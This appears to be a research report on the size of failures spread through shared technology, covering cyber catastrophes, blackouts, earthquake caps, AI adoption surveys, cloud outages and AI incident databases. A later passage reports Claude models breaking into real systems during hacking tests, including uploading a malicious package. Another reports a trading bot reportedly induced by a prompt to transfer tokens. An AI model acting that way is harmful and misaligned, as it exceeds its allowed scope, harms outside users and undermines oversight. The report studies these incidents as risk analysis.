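Wheatley and his co-authors suggest a reason for the pattern. Earlier research found that the size of a firm's largest division grows roughly as the firm's size to the power two thirds, an exponent close to both figures. If divisions keep separate computer systems, a thief who gets into one cannot reach the rest. An AI provider that stores the documents and conversations of thousands of client firms removes that protection, even if the clients' own systems never exchange messages.

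### Losses from cyber catastrophes

Insurers worry more about events that hit many organizations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied these events in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Only four events in that period cost around $1 billion or more, too few to fit a distribution. They therefore added more than 150 smaller events, each with at least two victims, assuming that small and large events follow the same distribution.

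They had a language model sort the claims into isolated losses and losses from a shared event. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. Insurance payments are a poor measure of total damage because policies have deductibles and upper limits, so they measured each event by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for yearly differences in claim volume. The four events of around $1 billion or more ranked first, second, third and seventh by this measure, so it tracks cost only roughly.

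A power law with an exponent of 1.74 was a plausible fit. The exponent for exceeding a given size is then 0.74, so each tenfold increase in size makes events at least that large about 5.5 times rarer. The paper states this factor correctly but misprints the calculation as 10^(−1.74) ≈ 0.183. The exponent there should be −0.74, since 10^(−1.74) is about 0.018.

The team refitted the law to 10,000 random resamples of the data and calculated the average wait for an event larger than any in the sample. The largest event in the sample, by number of victims, was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

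| Size relative to the MOVEit attack | Average wait (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 |

Henderson and colleagues read the third row as a loss of roughly $200 billion every two centuries. The standard deviation of the wait is three times its average, so the data hardly constrain it. Averaging the waits also makes the event look rarer than the fits imply. If half of the fits gave a wait of 50 years and half gave 350, the average wait would be 200 years, but the average annual chance would be 1 in 88. Multiplying 4.2 years by the factor of 5.5 twice gives 127 years.

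The fit also does not show whether the power law continues that far. A power law with an exponential cutoff and a log-normal curve both fitted slightly better on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. Henderson and his co-authors chose the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, so their estimate assumes no cutoff below a hundred times the size of the MOVEit attack.

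A longer record is evidence against a rising limit. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) catalogues 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Events between 1998 and 2004 account for 82 percent of the $356 billion total. The two largest were the SoBig worm of 2003 and the MyDoom worm of 2004, at about $73 billion each. The largest since 2009 is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine, at $13 billion. The four events of 2023 and 2024 together cost about $5 billion.

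The six largest losses are all among the first 14 events, which would happen about 2 percent of the time if sizes had no trend. Events also became rarer, with 14 in the first seven years and ten in the next twenty. Johansmeyer argues in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that the latest events are getting worse but remain manageable. The catalogue is consistent with both claims, with one event between 2009 and 2016 and four in 2023 and 2024, all of them small compared with the early worms.

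The early loss estimates are weak. Johansmeyer drew on 20 sources, several of them popular lists of famous viruses, and says that choosing among the estimates required judgement. For four of the early worms (Klez, SoBig, Swen and MyDoom), Johansmeyer relied on Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of exaggerating threats. Those four make up 57 percent of all losses in the catalogue. If Mi2g overstated them tenfold, the years to 2004 would still account for 64 percent of losses. If every early estimate were ten times too high, those years would account for 32 percent, slightly more than their share of the period covered. Losses could therefore have been flat if the early estimates were exaggerated that much, but a steady rise would require considerably greater exaggeration.

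The catalogue is also inconsistent with the insurance data. If the MOVEit attack cost $1 billion, as Johansmeyer estimates, the power law predicts a loss of $10 billion about once in 28 years. The catalogue has ten such losses in 27 years, although only three of them came after 2004. An exponent fitted to the calm years from 2020 to 2024 may be a poor guide to a period when attacks spread differently.

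Differences in how these events spread probably explain much of the change. SoBig and MyDoom copied themselves from one computer to the next by email, so they were cascades in the strict sense. In the events of 2023 and 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage, a fault or attack at one supplier hit its customers directly. Better filters and faster software updates can lower the branching ratio of a worm, but they don't help a customer whose only supplier has stopped working. The record therefore suggests that firms partly controlled the risk of very large losses from worms while becoming more dependent on suppliers whose failure could also cause such losses.

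### Blackouts

Blackout sizes also follow an approximate power law. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, analyzed six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. They grouped outages that overlapped in time into single events and found 558 events with ten or more outages. The density exponent was 2.3, which they report as a tail index of 1.3. They also cite a similar pattern in five years of data on long-distance transmission lines in North America.

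The largest event had 1,540 outages, and Ahmad and Dobson roughly estimate that a blackout of the whole system, the largest possible event, would have 5,000. Their power law predicts an event of more than 1,540 outages about once every seven or eight years, so the one event of that size in six years gives no sign of a cutoff below 1,540. If the power law held up to 5,000 outages, the whole system would black out about once every 35 years.

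This tail does not show that outages cause one another, because it may largely reflect how violent storms are. A storm can break hundreds of lines directly. When Ahmad and Dobson sorted the events by main cause, the density exponent was 1.5 for weather, about 2.0 for trees and 3.5 for everything else. The weather figure rests on only 29 events, but the difference is large. A storm is more like a fault in an AI model that many agents share than an error that passes from agent to agent.

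Six years of records from one utility cannot show whether the largest blackouts grow as grids become more connected. The simulated grids described earlier had fewer blackouts when joined, but the distribution of blackout sizes had a heavier tail. A single real blackout cannot test that result, but it can show how the connections affected that blackout.

On 28 April 2025 all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), from the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most significant event in Europe's power system in over two decades. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire load of both countries. The collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

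A panel of 49 experts, with chairs from two operators that the blackout did not affect, carried out the final investigation and found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators regulated voltage, and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the failure to control excess voltage a key factor. Excess voltage can spread failure in the same way as excess load. Protective equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage is too high. If that generator was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

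Links between national grids affected both the spread of the blackout and the recovery. Before the collapse, operators reduced exports from Spain to France to calm the oscillations, and the measures they took also raised the voltage. The generator disconnections that ENTSO-E lists were in Spain, but Portugal lost all its power too, so the link between the two countries carried the failure across the border. Protective equipment then cut the lines to France, and the rest of Europe kept its power. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France. Connections with France and Morocco later helped to restore supply, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025).

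The blackout reached the size cap for the peninsula but stayed far below the cap for the European grid, because the lines at the French border opened in time. The size of the failure therefore depended less on how many grids were connected than on where the connections could break. AI systems would need a similar device, but it is harder to build. Instruments can detect an abnormal voltage within a fraction of a second, while a wrong answer that one agent passes to another may look just like a right one.

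Almost all of Italy lost power in September 2003, when Europe's electricity markets were less integrated. That blackout and the 2025 one are too few to show whether the limit on blackout size in Europe is rising, constant or falling.

### Exposure, reporting and defence

None of these records is adjusted for the size of the system, so a rising maximum can mean only that there is more to lose. This is the best explanation for data breaches, since nobody could steal 3 billion records from one company until a company held that many. Growing exposure alone would also have raised the cost of cyber catastrophes, because far more business depends on computers now than in 2003. The largest losses fell instead, so something else must have offset the growth, unless the early estimates are badly wrong.

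Better reporting mainly increases the number of recorded breaches. By January 2015, 48 US states had laws requiring organizations to disclose breaches, and all 50 had them by 2019. European regulators received 64,684 breach-related cases in the first nine months of the EU's new data protection rules. Laws like these add small breaches that earlier lists missed, so a count that includes small events can rise even when nothing has worsened. The size of the largest recorded breach is less sensitive to reporting, because a very large breach is hard to hide forever, though it can stay hidden for years.

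Reporting delays also make the latest years look better than they were. In 2019 Wheatley and colleagues examined 214 breaches that reached a public database in the second half of 2012 and found that they had happened an average of 190 days earlier. In their own data, the last two years had about 80 percent of the usual number of large breaches, which they attribute mostly to late reports. More than a third of the breaches in the 2016 data had no known size. According to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, public filings left the cause of a third of breaches unclear in the first half of 2026, which makes it harder to follow the trend in hacking that the 2019 study found.

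Better defences can offset growth in exposure. Edwards and colleagues suggest that breaches may have stayed stable because attackers and defenders improved at about the same pace. The fall in worm losses is consistent with defence pulling ahead, as Johansmeyer interprets it, but the catalogue does not show whether losses fell because defences improved or because attackers' goals changed. If AI agents follow the same course, their largest cascades would come early, while defences are immature, and would not keep growing with the number of agents.

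The 2019 study reviews estimates that breaches cost about $148 per record when they involve up to 100,000 records and $1 to $5 per record when they involve more than 50 million. One analysis of moderate breaches found that total cost rises as size to the power 0.76, while another that included larger breaches found a power of 0.3. A breach of 3 billion records would cost 7.8 times as much as one of 200 million under the first rule, and 2.3 times as much under the second.

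The choice of rule for converting records to dollars also changes the tail exponent. The 2019 estimate for recent hacks, 1.35 for stolen records, becomes about 1.46 for dollars under the first rule and 2.17 under the second. Above 2, raising the cap has little effect on the average. The second rule is probably the better guide to the largest breaches, since its data included them. A growing maximum in records may therefore raise the average financial loss much less than it raises the average number of records stolen.

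## Estimating a cap from past events

Records of breaches and cyber losses don't show whether their power laws stop just beyond the largest known event or at a size a hundred times larger. Seismologists have studied the same problem since the 1960s, because insurers and designers of nuclear plants want to know the largest earthquake a region can produce. They have found that they can almost never determine this from a list of past earthquakes.

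### The truncated magnitude distribution

Earthquake magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each extra unit means about 32 times as much energy. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m is proportional to 10^(−bm), with b close to 1, so each extra unit makes earthquakes roughly ten times rarer. In terms of energy, this is a power law with α = 1 + b/1.5, or about 1.67, close to the 1.74 that Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber events.

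With a cap M, the density of magnitudes becomes

p(m) = β e^(−βm) / (e^(−βm₀) − e^(−βM)) for m between m₀ and M, and zero elsewhere

where β is b times the natural logarithm of 10, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude that the catalogue records completely. This is the sharply truncated power law again, written for the logarithm of size. For earthquakes below the cap, M appears only in the term e^(−βM), which is tiny. With b = 1 and m₀ = 4, moving the cap from 8 to 9 changes the density of every smaller earthquake by less than 0.01 percent. Thousands of small and middling earthquakes therefore fix the slope very precisely and say almost nothing about M.

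### Why the upper bound is usually infinite

A catalogue rules out any cap below its largest earthquake, µ. It can rule out a high cap only if that cap would have made an earthquake larger than µ very likely. As M rises, the chance that all N earthquakes stay at or below µ falls, but it never reaches zero. It levels off at

[1 − e^(−β(µ − m₀))]^N

which is the chance under a law with no cap at all. If this is more than 5 percent, the data cannot exclude any higher cap with 95 percent confidence, and the confidence interval has no upper end. The expression is roughly e^(−n), where n is the number of earthquakes above µ that the uncapped law predicts. Since e^(−3) is about 5 percent, a finite bound requires a gap where about three earthquakes should have been.

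*Estimation of the maximum magnitude* (Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl, 2011) showed that the confidence interval for the maximum magnitude M can be infinite at any confidence level. Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief about M with data, do not solve the problem. The updated probabilities add up to a finite total only if an upper limit is chosen in advance, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit. A better-informed prior helps little, because the data change it only when an extreme earthquake happens.

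Japan has one of the world's best earthquake catalogues, with 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 since the year 684. The largest, the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, had magnitude 9.0. An uncapped law with the Japanese slope (b = 0.92) predicts 2.6 earthquakes above magnitude 9.0, with a 7 percent chance of none. At 95 percent confidence, 13 centuries of data therefore cannot rule out an earthquake of infinite size, even though one is physically impossible.

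### Testing one maximum against another

*Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014) derives the best possible test for choosing between two proposed caps. The test uses only the largest earthquake in the catalogue, because all the others are almost equally likely under both caps. Wrongly rejecting the lower cap makes a society spend too much on protection, while wrongly keeping it makes the society prepare for too small a disaster.

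Suppose a test may reject the lower of two caps 5 percent of the time when it is correct, but may keep it only once in 10,000 cases when it is wrong, as the safety of a nuclear plant might require. The catalogue then needs about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit of the lower cap. If that cap is 7 and the catalogue is complete from magnitude 4, it needs about 10,000 earthquakes in total. Japan has 35 between magnitudes 8 and 9. Testing a cap of 9 against no cap there would wrongly keep the cap about 7 percent of the time. Reducing that to one in 10,000 would mean rejecting the cap more than 99 percent of the time even if it were correct.

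A hazard study for nuclear plants had proposed a range of maximum earthquake magnitudes for each of eight zones in and around northwestern Switzerland. Holschneider and colleagues calculated how long it would take to distinguish the lowest proposed maximum from the highest, with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other. The times ranged from about 500 to 3,700 years.

Some seismologists replace the sharp cap with a gradual taper, but the magnitude at which the taper begins is just as hard to estimate because it also affects only the few largest earthquakes. Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone*, concluded that even centuries of detailed history provide almost no information about the maximum unless they include several earthquakes close to it.

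### The Groningen gas field

Gas extraction has caused earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen since 1986. The Dutch meteorological institute estimated in 1995 that they could reach magnitude 3.3. A magnitude 3.6 earthquake occurred in 2012.

Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, are more optimistic about statistical estimates. They applied nine methods to 250 Groningen earthquakes of at least magnitude 1.5 and estimated caps between 3.61 and 3.80. Two of the methods use extreme value theory and don't assume that the Gutenberg–Richter law holds over the whole range. They gave caps of 3.75 and 3.77, with 90 percent upper bounds of 3.98 and 4.04. The largest earthquakes were also smaller than an unlimited law would predict, which suggests that a cap exists.

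To compare the methods, Beirlant and his co-authors simulated 5,000 catalogues for each of three true caps. The extreme-value methods had the lowest bias, but their estimates varied more from catalogue to catalogue than those of most other methods. Their upper bounds were also too low, so the true cap exceeded them more often than the intended 10 percent of the time. When the true cap was 4.5, eight of the nine methods, including both extreme-value ones, gave estimates that were too low on average. Without a cap, only 0.43 of 250 earthquakes would be expected to exceed 4.5, so the simulated catalogues contained little information about that cap.

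These results are compatible with the work of Holschneider and colleagues. Beirlant and colleagues note that the usual bound based on the Gutenberg–Richter law becomes infinite for Groningen at about 94 percent confidence, so they report 90 percent bounds. Extreme-value methods do better when the cap is close to the largest observed earthquake, but they cannot estimate a cap far above it.

Yue, Tawn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating experts' belief in upper tail inference*, consider intervals of this kind unrealistically narrow. An expert workshop in 2022 combined statistical and physical arguments and gave a range of 4.0 to 6.5 for Groningen, which is above all nine statistical estimates. An earthquake of magnitude 6.5 would release more than 10,000 times as much energy as one of 3.77.

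### A maximum for a stated period

The largest earthquake in the next 50 years is easier to estimate than the largest possible one. If a region has Λ earthquakes in such a period on average, the chance that none exceeds magnitude x is

exp(−Λ(1 − F(x)))

where F(x) is the share of earthquakes at or below x. This depends mainly on the rate and the slope, which ordinary earthquakes reveal. The cap matters little as long as an earthquake near it is very unlikely within the period.

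Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, consider a region with one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 per decade and b = 1. With no cap, the magnitude that has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years is about 6.0. A cap of 7.5 lowers that magnitude by 0.2 percent, and a cap of 8.5 by 0.02 percent. The cap does matter over thousands of years. For a 100,000-year horizon in the Lower Rhine region of Germany, they had to assume a cap of 8, and their estimate of about 7.5 depends on it.

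A forecast for a given period still needs the right rate and slope. In *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan*, Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues (2014) put the chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 9 at about 20 percent in any 30 years. The 2013 calculation, which relied on large historical earthquakes up to 30 years before Tohoku, had given 7 percent. A 20 percent chance in every 30 years implies about ten such earthquakes since 684, but the catalogue has one. The early records have gaps, but 20 percent may still be too high.

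### An example with 150 events

Suppose a record contains 150 events that follow a power law with the cyber-loss exponent of 1.74 and a smallest size of 1. The typical largest event is then 150^(1/0.74), or about 870. The expected number of events above ten times that size is only about 0.18.

| Cap | Events above it in a record of 150 if there were no cap | Chance that such an uncapped record has none above it | Average event with the cap |
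|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | 1.0 | 37% | 14 |
| 8,700 | 0.18 | 83% | 27 |
| 87,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 52 |
| 870,000 | 0.006 | 99.4% | 97 |

A cap of 8,700 would be very hard to detect, because a record with nothing above 8,700 is only 1.2 times as likely with that cap as with none. A finite upper bound on the cap at 95 percent confidence would take about 2,500 events, enough that three would be expected to exceed 8,700 if there were no cap. At 30 events a year, roughly the rate in the cyber data, collecting that many would take about 80 years.

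Forecasting the next 150 events helps only with sizes like those already seen. The chance that at least one event exceeds 870 is 63 percent without a cap and 56 percent with a cap of 8,700. But the size that at least one event has a 5 percent chance of exceeding is about 48,000 without a cap and 6,200 with it. The earthquake example avoided this problem because its caps were much further above any size likely within 50 years.

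### Errors by language models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tried to predict language models' severe errors from their small ones. Twenty-one models with downloadable weights answered 10,000 questions at five levels of difficulty, and other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confidently invented). Wang fitted a Gutenberg–Richter slope to each model's errors on the two easiest levels, then used it to predict the number of errors scoring 3 or more on the two hardest.

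The predictions gave some indication of which models would make more severe errors, but the rank correlation between predicted and observed numbers was 0.44, well below the threshold of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance for success. The predicted number was too low for 17 of the 21 models, within a factor of 1.5 for the other four, and too high for none.

Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and this was the cause rather than the slopes, which averaged 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. A model's record on easy work can therefore show how quickly its errors become rarer as severity increases, but still lead us to badly underestimate how many severe errors it will make on harder work. Companies make a similar change in difficulty when they move AI systems from drafting text to approving payments.

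The test provides no direct evidence about a cap, because its scale stops at 4. It also measures single answers, which cannot cause further failures. The fitted slopes also depend on where each fit starts. Larger models of conventional design had heavier tails when Wang chose a separate starting threshold for each model, but lighter tails when every fit started at the smallest errors.

### Arguing from how a system is built

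Suppose the cap in the 150-event example rises from 8,700 to 87,000. The average event size nearly doubles immediately, from 27 to 52, but only about one event in 1,000 exceeds the old cap. At 30 events a year, the first would take 34 years on average to occur, and it would show only that the cap is at least that large. Databases of AI incidents have the same limitation, and the systems they cover may change several times before such an event happens. Anyone claiming that linking AI systems has or has not raised the cap therefore has to argue from how the systems are built.

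The equivalent in seismology is evidence about faults. Holschneider and colleagues recommend geological data covering much longer periods than the catalogue, and information such as the greatest length of fault that could break. They warn that this evidence helps only if it is independent of the catalogue. Satellite measurements of ground movement over the same years add almost nothing, because they largely record the same earthquakes. In the Lower Rhine region, the largest earthquake in four centuries of records had a magnitude of 5.4. Geological traces point to a prehistoric one of about 6.7, which would have released roughly 90 times as much energy.

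Groningen also shows how a link can change the cap. Experts at a 2016 workshop put the largest possible earthquake at between magnitude 3.8 and 5.0, but allowed for up to 7.25 if gas extraction triggered natural faults outside the field. They found no evidence that extraction could trigger those faults. That depends on whether the stresses can reach them, which the catalogue of earthquakes inside the field could not have settled because it contains no earthquake of that kind.

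For AI systems, the corresponding evidence is a list of which firms run on the same model or data centre, which of them can work without it, and which connections would pass a failure on. The deliberate disconnection tests described earlier can check parts of this list without waiting for a disaster. This evidence would not give a precise cap either. The Groningen experts' range of 4.0 to 6.5 covers a factor of more than 5,000 in energy, even though they knew a great deal about the field.

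## Failures of shared technology and AI incidents since 2024

Official surveys in 2026 give a first picture of how AI connects firms. They show how many firms use it, how much they let it do on its own, and how few companies supply it. Recent outages show how far a fault at a shared supplier can spread. Databases of AI incidents show how little anyone has measured the size of AI failures.

### How widely firms use AI

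In May 2026, 19.8 percent of US businesses reported having used AI in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports shares of 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37 percent. Use in many sectors had hardly changed since December.

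The share of firms using AI understates its reach, because large firms use it more and employ most people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them for the Federal Reserve. In a survey of executives, 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week.

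Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is that the surveys sample and weight firms differently. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since weighting the Census figure by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. Much of the rest probably comes from what people count as use. An executive may report a pilot project that nobody would miss if it stopped. None of these surveys measures whether a firm could carry on without AI, which determines the damage if a shared model fails.

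### Agents and their suppliers in British finance

British regulators asked more detailed questions in an October survey of 196 financial firms, summarized in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these firms, 86 percent used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80 percent had AI agents. Most used them to support human decisions. Among these firms, 46 percent had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for some actions, and only 2 percent had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

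British finance therefore currently has few links through which failures could spread from one firm's agents to another's. Dependence on shared suppliers is much more advanced. Outside companies supplied 39 percent of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33 percent in 2024. Among the systems firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35 to 53 percent. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of cloud and computing relationships. Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the top three at 73 percent of cloud, 44 percent of model and 33 percent of data providers, although the respondents and questions changed between the surveys.

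If three providers hold 79 percent of the relationships, the largest holds at least 26 percent, close to the 30 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 firms that share a cloud provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. If US firms that use AI each chose one provider, in those proportions, an outage at the largest would affect at least 5 percent of all firms, and about 9 percent when weighted by employment.

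In the British survey, only 24 percent of firms had in-depth knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group said that firms have limited control over updates, which suppliers often make at short notice. Many firms' systems can therefore change on the same day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) considers dependence on suppliers particularly hard for regulators to monitor because they lack data.

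Financial links can also spread failures. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee that monitors systemic risk warned in November that the financing of AI investment had become complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress more likely to pass from one market to another. A fall in the value of AI companies could spread this way without any AI system malfunctioning.

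### Three outages at shared suppliers

None of the three largest recent outages began in an AI model, but AI services now rest on suppliers of the same kind.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for Windows computers. The computers crashed, and crashed again when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them served airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which spared machines that were offline during that time. The crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand on many of them.

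The CrowdStrike outage was a failure of a shared dependency, so its size depended on how many customers received the update before CrowdStrike withdrew it. If the company had first sent the update to 1 percent of customers, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages.

Some of the damage did spread afterwards. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog. The airline estimated its losses at about $500 million. Other large US airlines recovered sooner.

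Estimates of the CrowdStrike outage's total cost vary enough to change the conclusions drawn from the loss records. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer's catalogue lists about $5 billion for the four catastrophes of 2023 and 2024 combined. In a footnote, Trout and colleagues put US losses from the outage alone at tens of billions of dollars. If they are right, the outage cost more than the NotPetya attack of 2017, and losses have declined less since the early worms than the catalogue suggests.

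The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 combined a shared dependency with a cascade inside Amazon, in which each failure caused the next. According to Amazon, two automated processes in its Virginia region interfered with each other and left a major database service with an empty internet address record. Engineers restored the record after about two and a half hours. By then the system that manages Amazon's rented servers, which relied on the database, had lost track of many machines, and it became overloaded when it tried to recover them all at once. New servers then started without working network connections, which led the load balancers to remove healthy capacity.

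For customers, however, the outage came from a single source. It interrupted Snapchat, Roblox, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and the website of the UK tax authority. The risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Amazon's engineers stopped the cascade by limiting how fast customers could start new servers and by switching off an automatic safeguard that was making the outage worse. Most other regions kept working, as the French grid did in the Iberian blackout, though some services elsewhere failed because they relied on the Virginia region.

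Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of roughly a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognize automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software crashed on servers around the world. Cloudflare's system produced a new file every few minutes, and some were good, so service repeatedly failed and recovered, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They ended the outage by stopping production of the file and distributing an older version. The failure reached customers through the system that copied the file to every server within minutes, not by spreading from one customer to another.

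The outage cut off both ChatGPT and Claude, so a firm that kept an account with each as a precaution would have lost access to both. Competing models share errors, and they can also become unavailable together because they share a supplier that the customer has never dealt with.

| Outage | Time to correct the original fault | Time until service was largely normal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | about 10 days |
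| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | about 2.5 hours | about 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 hours | about 6 hours |

Recovery took longest where repairs had to be made on customers' own systems. An AI provider can replace a faulty model centrally, just as Cloudflare made its repair centrally, so a simple loss of service might last only hours. Recovering from a model that had been giving wrong answers would be more like the CrowdStrike case, because every customer would have to find and undo what its agents had done in the meantime.

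### Outages that coincide

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Tech outages are piling up* that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

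Five unrelated outages in a week may be a coincidence. If outages of this size happened independently and once a week on average, the chance of at least one calendar week with five or more in a given year would be 17 percent. If they happened once every two weeks on average, it would be under 1 percent. Without an agreed count of major outages, nobody can say which rate is closer to the truth.

The outages may also share a looser cause, because organizations have been rushing to fix security flaws that AI tools discovered, and rushed fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the National Security Agency's outage. If the outages do share this cause, AI affected many organizations at once without connecting them, which would make more outages fall in the same week but would not make them spread from one organization to another.

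### Losing a model for nineteen days

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The withdrawal is the closest event so far to a deliberate test of what happens when a widely shared model becomes unavailable.

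Nobody appears to have measured how many customers switched models after the removal, which models they switched to, or how much work stopped in the meantime. Trout and colleagues mention the removal as a sign that models have become more dangerous, not as a test of how much firms depend on them. Since the order covered only two models, customers could presumably fall back on Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, though with some loss of quality.

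Even with good records, the episode would probably understate the danger. Trout and colleagues say Anthropic unveiled its first model of this class in April, so no customer could have relied on one for more than about ten weeks. Few firms would have dismissed staff or redesigned their work around it in that time. Customers also knew at once that the models were gone, which gave them a reason to switch that they would not have had if their agents had kept working but made subtle mistakes.

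The failure was a clear case of a shared dependency because the order reached every user through one supplier and nothing passed between users. Trout and colleagues report that the US government also doubted whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough, and that it barred or delayed wider releases partly for reasons of national security. A firm that spreads its work over several American model providers can still depend on one regulator, which could remove all of those providers' best models at once.

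### A malicious package

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download ready-made code. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

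Anyone who installed the package while it was available was exposed, as were automated systems that fetch code without human review. Deleting a package from a repository stops new installations but does not clean the machines that already have it. The number of installations would be the natural measure of the event's size, but public accounts give much less detail about it than about the models' behaviour.

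A malicious package can cause a cascade if it copies itself after installation. In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud stole the passwords and access keys of programmers who had installed an infected package. It used these credentials to infect other packages that the same programmers maintained, and the cascade reached more than 500 packages. A package that cannot copy itself reaches only the people who choose to install it, so the Claude incident looks more like a small failure at a shared point. The four incidents were also not independent, because the same configuration error and the same kind of misjudgement were behind all of them.

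### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, contains a few cases of errors passing between systems. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. In one, a user's Morse code prompt reportedly induced a trading bot linked to xAI's Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, a security company's AI-assisted report allegedly led others to block the internet addresses of an innocent video service. Both chains stopped after a step or two. In a third entry, which resembles the failure of a shared dependency, an automated moderation system at the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

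Of the 148 entries, 11 fall into Atherton's category of agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 about scams and impersonation and 25 about political influence. These counts do not measure how often each kind of harm happens because, as Atherton warns, they partly reflect what the editors chose to look for. For example, an election in Kosovo prompted a search through the local press that turned up older reports. The incidents date from 2020 to 2026, and a plot of entries over time would reflect the editors' work as well as the behaviour of AI systems.

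Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology add severity grades to this collection in their AI Incident Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Malicious use accounts for 567 of them and failures of AI systems for 314. Each incident has grades from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, and separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

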